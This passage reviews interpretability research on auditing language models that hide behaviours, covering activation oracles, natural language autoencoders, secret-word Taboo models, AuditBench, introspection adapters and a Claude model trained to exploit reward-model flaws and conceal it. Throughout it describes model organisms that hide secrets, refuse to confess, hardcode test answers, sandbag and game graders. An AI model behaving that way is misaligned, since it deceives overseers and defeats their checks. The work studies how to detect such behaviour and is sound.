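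On Taboo models, the oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. Both figures are low compared with those in the table above, but this test was harder because ordinary chat made up 90% of the models' fine-tuning data and the prompts were direct demands for the word rather than requests for a hint. The oracle did noticeably better with only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn than with activations from the whole prompt, but an auditor who doesn't know the word has no easy way to find the best token.

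Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and, having had no training in expressing uncertainty, usually give an answer anyway.

### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle, researchers need questions about activations whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. A verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. A reconstructor receives only the description and outputs a vector R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

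L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²].

To judge the result, they compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²].

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Both models start as copies of the target model. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. The reconstructor then continues training with ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward, because gradients can't pass through the words it samples. The finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

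The objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The initial training and a penalty term keep the text readable, but it often contains invented details. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

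The objective also penalizes the omission of a faint concept only slightly, even if that concept matters a great deal to an auditor. The activations have length 1, so if a concept contributes a component of length 0.1, leaving it out of the description adds only about 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error.

Some descriptions do capture information that the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with the word "rabbit". The researchers changed references to rabbits in the description to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Later sections cover how the autoencoders were used in auditing a reward-seeking model and how verbalisers scored on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours.

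### One prompt, three secret words

A verbaliser is trained for one model, but an auditor will often have a fine-tuned copy of it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues tested whether the published verbalisers still work on such copies (*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, September 2026). They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", giving 12 Taboo models, and left the verbalisers unchanged. The verbalisers' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

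The strongest part of the experiment is the comparison between models that hide different words. The three versions of each base model received the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word. On these prompts, the descriptions named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. At one token of the same question, the description mentioned a celestial body for the "moon" model, a boat for the "ship" model, and ice and weather for the "snow" model. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

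The secret word was also readable before the model began to reply. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, descriptions named it at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of those in the reply. This resembles the constant push in the previous section, since the concept is already active while the model processes the question.

Torrielli and colleagues knew which word to count, so these rates don't measure how easily an auditor would find it. An auditor would have to notice that "moon" recurs among many other claims, some of them invented. But the auditor wouldn't need to read every position. A simple ranking by place in the chat format selected 5% of positions, and these contained a relevant description in nearly as many conversations (96%) as the full set did.

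### An oracle that stopped reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a verbaliser on the suspect model itself, to get it used to that model's activations, can backfire. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hide "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", then trained oracles on the resulting models' activations. Every oracle had the same training questions, and only the model that supplied the activations differed.

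For models that were trained only on the game and gave hints willingly, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a model with the same word named it 35% of the time. Counting close associates of the word as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

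Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva trained models that hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and an oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

The information was still in the activations. Linear probes on the Taboo models identified the secret word with more than 98% accuracy, even while the models were answering arithmetic questions. This figure overstates the evidence because the probe's training and test data included examples from the same fine-tuned model, so the probe may have learned to recognise each model instead of its word. The oracle trained on the original Qwen model provides better evidence, because its training included no Taboo model and it still produced the word itself. It did well even when the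 researchers forced a willing model to reply with a neutral phrase such as "I understand", which gave the oracle no hints.

Information about the word also reached the late layers of the failing oracles. A probe near their last layer identified the word about 93% of the time when the Taboo model was giving hints, as it did in the original oracle, though this probe has the same weakness as the other one. But the median rank of "leaf" under the logit lens at that layer was 3 in the original oracle, 68 in the one trained on the "moon" model, and 8,788 in the one trained on the "leaf" model. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's own fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the word's probability partly recovered, which indicates that the training had changed how the oracle turned the information into words.

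A likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the "leaf" signal, which was present throughout its training but almost never relevant to the answer. The experiments don't test this directly, and they cover five words in one base model. They do show that an auditor can't treat a verbaliser's failure to name a concept as evidence that the concept is absent. The oracle's confidence wouldn't reveal the failure either, since the failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word.

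### Correct answers from the wrong source

Verbalisers can also make the opposite error and report something that the target model doesn't represent. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes two ways this happens. One is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs words near the activation and bases its answer on them. The oracle's training encourages this because most of the training questions ask for nearby words. For example, if the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about it, the oracle may have recovered only the text.

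The oracle is also a capable language model and can answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues saw this with Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. The oracle, itself a fine-tuned Qwen model, answered about as well or better without any activations. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives a subtler example. A model's activations may encode several clues that a user is Irish without encoding that conclusion. An oracle that receives those clues may draw the conclusion itself, and the auditor would wrongly attribute it to the model.

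Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed three tasks in which nearby text would not help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12" whatever the problem, even for 1 + 1.

The second task used questions on which the model changed its answer to match a user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish these responses from ones the model wrote when the user stated no preference. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data.

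In the third, the model worked on logic puzzles, some of which lacked a necessary fact. The researchers inserted the same 54 neutral passages into its reasoning on complete and incomplete puzzles. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the passages when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was incomplete, and gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 pairs. It identified the missing fact at most once.

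As with the silent "leaf" oracle, it isn't clear without a reliable probe that the activations contained the answer, especially for long calculations that the model had to do without writing any steps. These failures are a good reason not to rely on the oracles for such tasks, but they don't show what the target model represented.

### Better oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think calibration largely explains the result on user preferences. Their oracles tended to answer "No" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 0.50 on a similar task. The difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.83. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, so this explanation works only if they computed it from the final answers rather than the underlying scores.

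Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They wrote questions about what a model would do later in its reasoning, choosing ones that the preceding text alone would not answer. They fed the oracle five adjacent layers instead of one and trained it on text the target model had written. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They describe the oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. The oracles still often invent details.

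Sampling several answers helps catch some of these made-up answers. A single answer was correct 46.6% of the time on Taboo models. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Agreement is less useful against a blind spot, because an oracle that assigns high probability to the wrong word may well repeat it.

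### Checking a verbaliser's answer

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check. Torrielli and colleagues' comparison suggests another control, giving the verbaliser the base model's activations on identical text. An independent probe helps when the verbaliser doesn't report the concept. The table applies these controls to a model that may be hiding "moon".

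| Verbaliser's answer | Result of the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Moon" | Also "moon" without activations | The verbaliser's own knowledge or habits |
| "Moon" | Also "moon" with the base model's activations | The text, or something the base model already represented |
| "Moon" | "Moon" in neither control | Information that fine-tuning added to the activations |
| Something else | A probe decodes "moon" | The verbaliser failed |
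| Something else | A probe finds nothing either | The concept may be absent, or the probe may have failed too |

The auditor has to test the probe on fine-tuned models that were not in its training data, because otherwise it may only have learned to identify individual models, as in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment. A probe also needs labelled examples, so the auditor can use it to test a suspicion about "moon" but not to find the word in the first place. An auditor with no word in mind could instead apply the logit lens to averaged activation differences, as in ADL. In Bersia and Gaintseva's tests, this method ranked the secret word high when the model was giving hints, but did much worse when the model refused or the prompt was about something else.

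## The same hidden behaviour taught by documents or by demonstrations

The Taboo models all learned their words from conversations, so they can't show whether the kind of training data affects what an auditor finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained the same hidden behaviours into copies of the same base model, using either documents that describe the behaviour or chat transcripts in which an assistant demonstrates it. An automated auditor found the behaviour more often in the document-trained models. This could be because documents create a represented concept while demonstrations create only a functional edit, but the result alone doesn't show this.

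### Fourteen behaviours and two kinds of training data

The base model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and every fine-tuned version plays "PRISM-4", an assistant from an invented company. Some of the 14 behaviours are obvious habits, such as flattering the user. Others depend on context. For example, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

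For the demonstration route, the researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet to play PRISM-4 and show the behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations and trained only on the assistant's messages. For the document route, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Both routes used rank-64 LoRA adapters.

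Many of the resulting models would describe their behaviour when asked, which the benchmark calls confessing. On held-out prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues measured confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for demonstration-trained ones. To make the audits harder, they trained a second adapter against confession and added its weights to those of the first. One version used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The other used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as negative examples. Fourteen behaviours, two routes and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models. A parallel set is based on Qwen 3 14B.

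Every document-trained model in the benchmark also learned from some demonstrations. Both kinds of training against confession included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour so that the models wouldn't lose it.

### Success by tool and by training route

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that can always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. Four of these tools need no access to the model's internals:

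- prefilling, which forces a reply to begin with chosen words
- user sampling, which makes the model write the user's message
- text completion, which has the model continue raw text without the chat format
- Petri, an automated auditing program that supplies its own test conversations.

Three more are "scaffolded" versions of the first three, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. The other five are white-box tools, which use the model's activations. They are a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

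At the end of each run, the agent makes ten guesses. The run succeeds if a grading model finds the true behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model.

| Agent's tools | Success rate on all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
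| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These are corrected figures. A bug in the original KTO data had taught some models to carry on and write the user's next message, so the researchers fixed the data and retrained them.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with KTO. The gap between document-trained and demonstration-trained models depends heavily on the tool. Among the models with SFT, the agent using chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% on demonstration-trained ones. With the white-box tools, it averaged 46.9% on the document-trained models and did about as well as with chat alone on the demonstration-trained ones. With scaffolded text completion, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained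 models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate with that tool was 58.0%, so its average on demonstration-trained models must have been about 31%.

On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone, whether the hidden behaviour had been taught by documents or by demonstrations. On the KTO models taught by demonstrations, nine of the twelve tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

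### Evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can reveal good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent doesn't use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other cases the tool distracts the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

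The agent can also have the right evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. For example, one model hardcodes the answers to programming tests that it can't solve honestly. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A low success rate for a white-box tool therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the activations.

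Readings of the models' internals helped in some cases. On a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 with scaffolded text completion, which needs no access to the model's internals.

### Why documents might create a concept

A model trained only on documents about PRISM-4 has no example replies to imitate. It can flatter a user only if it has learned that PRISM-4 flatters people and applies this to itself when the system prompt gives it that name. This looks like a represented concept that causes the behaviour, similar to the signal g in the chocolate example. Demonstrations train the flattering replies directly, so the model could produce them just by learning a new response to familiar inputs.

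Sheshadri and colleagues don't propose or test this interpretation. They note that scaffolded text completion suits the format of the training documents, and that models trained on descriptions of a behaviour seem easier to audit. The benchmark measures whether an agent can name the behaviour, not which internal signals the behaviour depends on. The two sets of models also differ in other ways that could explain the difference in how easy they are to audit.

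The most obvious difference is how much of the training text names the behaviour. The documents were generated with instructions to state the behaviour in every key fact, while the transcripts came from a Claude model instructed never to acknowledge it. Training on the documents therefore teaches a model to write descriptions of the behaviour, which training on the transcripts mostly doesn't. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that passages about "PRISM-4" turn up unprompted in several AuditBench models, including the flattery one. A tool that picks up such passages may have found a memory of the documents that plays no part in the flattery. In the first section's terms, the information would be decodable but unused.

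Training against confession also affects document-trained and demonstration-trained models differently. The training used the chat format, so it gave the models little practice at withholding the behaviour in raw text. This is probably why scaffolded text completion did almost as well against KTO as against SFT on document-trained models. The document-trained models also confessed far more to begin with, so the training had more to suppress.

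The choice of prompts also matters. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle readings came from 50 general questions of the kind an investigator might ask. These questions suit a model trained on reports about itself. A concept learned from demonstrations might be active only when the behaviour occurs, in which case readings from other prompts would not detect it.

With contextual optimism, for example, the two training routes hardly differed once the agent had a suitable prompt. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling, however, made the models write messages from users who claimed to work for Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the models treat such users. It then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with SFT.

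### Matching the strength of the behaviour

Finally, one training route might produce stronger behaviour than the other. All 56 models show their behaviour more than the base model does, but the benchmark doesn't match its strength across routes, and the differences between models can be large. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using the original Qwen3-14B as a control. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly exceeded the control's rate.

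Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did control for the strength of the behaviour. They trained two models of about a billion parameters each to show three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military contexts. Their methods included training on documents, training on demonstrations and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For each behaviour and base model, they adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed the behaviour about equally often on trigger prompts.

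Large differences in readability remained, so strength can't fully explain them. But no training method consistently gave the most readable results, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the base model and the reading method. If documents reliably created a readable concept and demonstrations did not, the results should have been more consistent, at least in models of this size.

A further experiment suggests that "demonstrations" is too broad a category. Szablewski and colleagues used their trained models as teachers and trained new models, the students, on transcripts the teachers had written. Activation oracles applied to the students led to the right behaviour in 28.9% of cases when the teacher had learned from demonstrations, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned through DPO. The researchers had tried to match each student's behaviour to its teacher's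 in strength, so the source of the transcripts evidently mattered a great deal.

### Rank truncation and adversarial decoding

Two other methods compare an AuditBench model with a reference model, which the benchmark's own tools don't do. The first, rank truncation, uses the singular value decomposition from the section on trojan5. For each changed matrix, it keeps only the strongest term,

ΔW → σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

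and adds the result back to the base model. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* gives the motivation, which is that a single term often dominates. A matrix's stable rank measures this:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

A matrix with singular values of 10, 4 and 2 has a stable rank of (100 + 16 + 4) / 100 = 1.2, close to the minimum of 1. In one document-trained Qwen adapter from AuditBench, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The hope is that the strongest term contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the effects of training against confession, so that removing the weaker terms leaves a model that still has the behaviour but will confess to it.

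The truncated models answered 15 prompts that invited a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from their answers. It found the behaviour in 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of demonstration-trained ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the prompts and the investigator differ from AuditBench's. With its full adapter, one model with contextual optimism had said only that it hedges too much. After truncation, it suggested that it might be too agreeable towards users with certain credentials.

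The post offers two explanations for the difference between training on documents and training on demonstrations. First, truncation can at best restore the model as it was before the training against confession, and demonstration-trained models rarely confessed even then. Second, their weight changes are less concentrated in one direction, which may make the behaviour harder to separate from its concealment. The post treats the mechanism as unverified. The test also can't settle the question of concepts, because it measured whether the truncated models could describe the behaviour, not whether they still showed it.

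The second method, adversarial decoding, works on output scores. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes it as amplifying the differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference. In its simplest form, such amplification replaces a token's score s with

s(fine-tuned) + α[s(fine-tuned) − s(reference)].

Suppose a revealing word scores 1 in the fine-tuned model and −2 in the reference, while a bland word scores 4 in both. In the fine-tuned model, the bland word is about 20 times as likely as the revealing one. With α = 2, the revealing word's score rises to 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 while the bland word's stays at 4, so the revealing word becomes about 20 times as likely as the bland one. Kocher and colleagues trace this kind of amplification to earlier work on bringing out rare behaviours.

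Adversarial decoding matched rank truncation on AuditBench. It also worked without the base model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. But amplification can recover training text as well as behaviour. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) used a similar technique on models trained on false documents and recovered exact names and numbers, along with material from the stories that the document generator had written around the facts. This supports the suspicion that document-trained models are easy to audit partly because they reproduce text from their training documents.

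### Introspection adapters

If demonstrations left nothing in a model that corresponds to a description of its behaviour, it should be hard to get the model to describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that it often isn't. They built several hundred fine-tuned models with known behaviours, mostly from demonstrations, and trained one additional LoRA adapter to work on all of them. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the adapter that gives model i its behaviour, and A the shared introspection adapter, training minimises

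−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where x is a question such as "Are there any unusual characteristics that might influence your answers?" and y is a correct description of the behaviour. Only A changes. A second round of training, with DPO, teaches it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. An auditor can then add A to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask it about itself.

With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in the benchmark's corrected results, so the adapter's lead is uncertain. The adapter gave at least some correct answers for 50 of the 56 models. Since 28 of the 56 learned from demonstrations, the 50 must include at least 22 of those. For two demonstration-trained models, one with contextual optimism and one that hardcodes tests, the rate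 of correct descriptions rose from 0% to between 22% and 26%.

The adapter can also be simple. In experiments on Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even one fixed vector, added at layer 20, made correct descriptions 2.38 times as frequent as they were without an adapter. A fixed vector can't contain a different description for every model, so the details must come from the fine-tuned model. The logit lens also showed words related to one trained habit, adding safety warnings, before the adapter was in place, but they faded before the last layers and didn't reach the answer. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out information the models already had.

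This weakens the idea that demonstrations leave only a functional edit, but doesn't refute it. An edit that favours words about safety could also affect how a model completes a sentence about itself, especially with an adapter that encourages such sentences. The model might then name the habit even though no concept of the habit was causing it.

The adapter also has a high false-positive rate and tends to report behaviours from its own training set. In a test on two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of answers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models without that behaviour.

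In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that such an adapter quickly memorises its training models, after which its results on AuditBench get slightly worse. To prevent this, they averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and used the mixtures, with combined descriptions, as extra training examples. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

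### A verbaliser on the same models

*NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes an exploratory test of the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. It covers 84 models, made up of the benchmark's 56 and the 28 versions that had not yet been trained against confessing. The verbaliser described activations at selected tokens, and these descriptions were then scored on two of AuditBench's evaluations, "single-turn" and "strong evidence". Three context-dependent behaviours scored zero on "single-turn" but higher on "strong evidence", with 0.34 for writing exploitable reward functions and 0.16 each for contextual optimism and scepticism about AI regulation.

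The post interprets this as a difference between single prompts and longer conversations, in which context-dependent behaviours have more chance to appear. AuditBench defines the two evaluations differently. In the single-turn evaluation, a language model sees all of a tool's outputs at once and guesses the behaviour. In the strong-evidence evaluation, a judge already knows the behaviour and decides whether each output points to it. If the test followed these definitions, the result mainly shows that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown one, which would be another case of the tool-to-agent gap.

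The same caution applies to KTO. With one way of selecting tokens, KTO reduced the single-turn score from 0.40 to 0 but the strong-evidence score only from 0.177 to 0.082. Some evidence may have survived but been too weak to suggest the behaviour to anyone who didn't already know it. But a judge looking for a particular behaviour can also see it in vague text, so a score as low as 0.082 needs to be compared with the score from a judge looking for the wrong behaviour.

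### An experiment that could decide it

To test the interpretation properly, researchers would have to vary the training route separately from the amount of text that names the behaviour. For flattery, they could train one model on documents about PRISM-4 and a second on demonstrations. A third would get the same demonstrations plus documents that describe flattery at length but attribute it to a different assistant. A fourth would learn from documents that recount PRISM-4's flattering replies without ever naming the pattern. The first and fourth models would get no demonstrations at any stage. All four would have to flatter equally often on held-out prompts, and none would be trained against confession in the first comparison.

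The researchers would then take readings from every model on the same prompts, including some that bring out flattery. If the third model were as readable as the first, text about flattery would be enough to explain the difference between the routes.

To test whether the flattery depends on the concept, the researchers would look for a direction that represents "PRISM-4 flatters people" and set the activation along it to its base-model value while the model answers ordinary requests, as Minder and colleagues did with their traces. Suppose each model flatters on 80% of suitable prompts. If the rate fell to 20% in the document-trained model and stayed near 80% in the demonstration-trained one, that would be good evidence that only the document-trained model's flattery depends on the concept. If it fell in both, both kinds of training would have created a concept that the model uses. If it fell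 in neither, the description might play no part in either model's flattery, or the researchers might have found the wrong direction.

As a control, researchers would need to change other directions by the same amount. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several behaviours and base models, because Szablewski and colleagues' rankings changed with both. Their study comes closest to this design. It matched the strength of the behaviour across routes but did not test whether the behaviour depended on the concepts its methods could read.

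## A model trained to please its graders

AuditBench does not settle whether its models' habits depend on concepts that correspond to them. Researchers have come closer to an answer for one older model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the flaws of reward models and conceal that it does so. A reward model is a network that predicts how human raters would score an answer. Developers use its scores in RLHF because asking people to rate every answer would be too slow. This version of Haiku has the chocolate habit described in the first section, and it is the best-developed case for a represented concept.

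### Forty-seven trained habits and five untrained ones

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise the model's training, which had two stages. The first continued its pretraining on text that included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others are dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and not to say why.

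The model therefore read about the other five preferences but had no training in acting on them. One is for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and another is for answers that tell the user to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number, whenever the law comes up. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that the second stage made the model more likely to act on both the trained and untrained preferences. By the end, it added the extra verse to about 85% of its answers to one request for a poem.

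To see why this matters, suppose that cᵢ is 1 when a prompt offers an opportunity for habit i and 0 otherwise. If training makes a separate edit for each habit, the habit's score is

sᵢ = wᵢcᵢ,

and each weight wᵢ changes only when cᵢ is 1 in some training example. Training on 47 habits leaves the other five weights where they were. With a shared concept, the score is instead

sᵢ = g·mᵢcᵢ,

where mᵢ is how strongly the documents link habit i to reward models, and g is how strongly the model acts on what reward models like. Say the documents set every mᵢ to 1 and leave g at 0.5. If training on 47 habits raises g to 3, the scores of all 52 rise from 0.5 to 3, which multiplies the odds of each by exp(2.5), or about 12. The right baseline is the model after the first stage, because the documents alone may already produce some of each habit.

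Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe a stricter test that uses preferences neither stage mentioned. The model reads several news articles, one of which reveals, for example, that reward models prefer bullet points. It then answers a question about a different article. Control prompts attribute the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Over the Haiku model's training, the gap between how often it acted on reward models' preferences and how often it acted on people's grew by 11 percentage points. A general willingness to follow any stated preference wouldn't widen that gap.

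### Other routes to the same result

The habits are less separate than the formulas assume. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for some top law schools and sampled 50 continuations from the end of its list. The model told the user to call 9-1-1 in 42% of them and encouraged voting in 56%. Only the voting advice is a trained habit, but both are unrequested civic advice added to a finished answer. The extra verse is also added to a finished answer. A single functional edit that makes the model add something at the end could strengthen all three, with the documents supplying the content. It would not explain the new preference for bullet points, although that effect is modest, at 11 points.

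The model may instead have learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents, without regard for what a grader wants. It would then show all 52 habits but not respond to a new preference in the prompt. This explanation fits the replication better than the original. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and then with DPO. This model also became more likely to act on its five untrained preferences, but it favoured reward models' new preferences only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

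The training data could also have leaked information about the untrained habits. In the replication, a language model filtered out examples in which an untrained preference was applicable or the answer acted on it. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better answers alone, the untrained habits became rarer than after the documents stage. They suspect that filtering mistakes explain this odd result. If the filter missed examples in which the model could have acted on an untrained preference but didn't, supervised fine-tuning would teach it not to. DPO would not, because a pair in which neither answer acts on the preference teaches nothing about it. Missed examples of this kind would make generalisation look weaker than it was, while missed examples that did show an untrained habit would make it look stronger.

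Whatever the reason, only one version of the Llama model generalised, although both had been trained on the same documents. Documents that describe a motive evidently don't guarantee that later training will use it.

### A feature that is active in every chat

Lindsey and colleagues examined the Haiku model with a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder replaces the MLP layers and shows which features strengthen which others. They trained it on pretraining text, including the Oxford documents, but not on chats. One feature was active almost only on text about the study or the biases it describes.

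They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format, with "Human" and "Assistant" labels. The feature was active in all 100. Without the labels, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which is relevant to one of the biases. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the chats and at most 3% of the unlabelled versions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had built the idea of reward-model bias into the model's Assistant character.

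A feature that is active in every chat can't determine which habit is appropriate, so that has to come from the rest of the context. In the poem example, the bias features combine with poetry features to activate features for adding to a finished text. In the formula above, g represents the bias features and cᵢ the poetry features.

To test whether the model uses the bias features, the researchers inhibited them and measured the effect on the output.

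| Habit | Trained? | Normal output | Output with bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra verse after a poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouragement to vote, same prompt | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

(The first row gives the probability of starting the verse at one point in the answer, so it is lower than the 85% above.)

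This kind of evidence was missing for the AuditBench models. The bias features carry information about the Oxford study, and the untrained habits depend on them, so both conditions for a represented concept hold. However, the results cover only three prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also usually inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. This is a stronger intervention than removing the feature, so the table may overstate how much the habits normally depend on the features.

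In the chocolate row, the tracing found both explanations at work. The bias features make "Chocolate" only slightly more likely. Most of the increase comes from features for things like herbs and aromatics, which are unrelated to chocolate but now raise its score directly. Lindsey and colleagues call this a "hardwired" bias, and it closely resembles the reweighted model in the first section.

Inhibiting a concept can change the model's answer even if the concept has only a weak influence. Suppose the hardwired path adds 3 to the score of "Chocolate", the concept adds 1, and "Vegetables" scores 3.5. The model answers "Chocolate", which scores 4 in total. Inhibiting the concept lowers that score to 3, so the model answers "Vegetables", although the concept supplied only a quarter of the original score for "Chocolate". A successful intervention therefore shows that the concept contributes to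 the habit, but not that it is the main cause.

Training had no examples of the untrained habits from which to build a direct path, so those habits had to rely on something more general. Untrained behaviour should therefore be more useful to an auditor checking whether a model has a general motive than a habit trained on thousands of examples.

### Readings without the training documents

Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder had learned from the Oxford documents, which an outside auditor wouldn't have access to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (the verbaliser and reconstructor pair described in the section on secret words) on generic text. Both read the layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias.

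The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for their shared cause. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, in which auditing agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's training data and failed with one that had not been trained on the documents.

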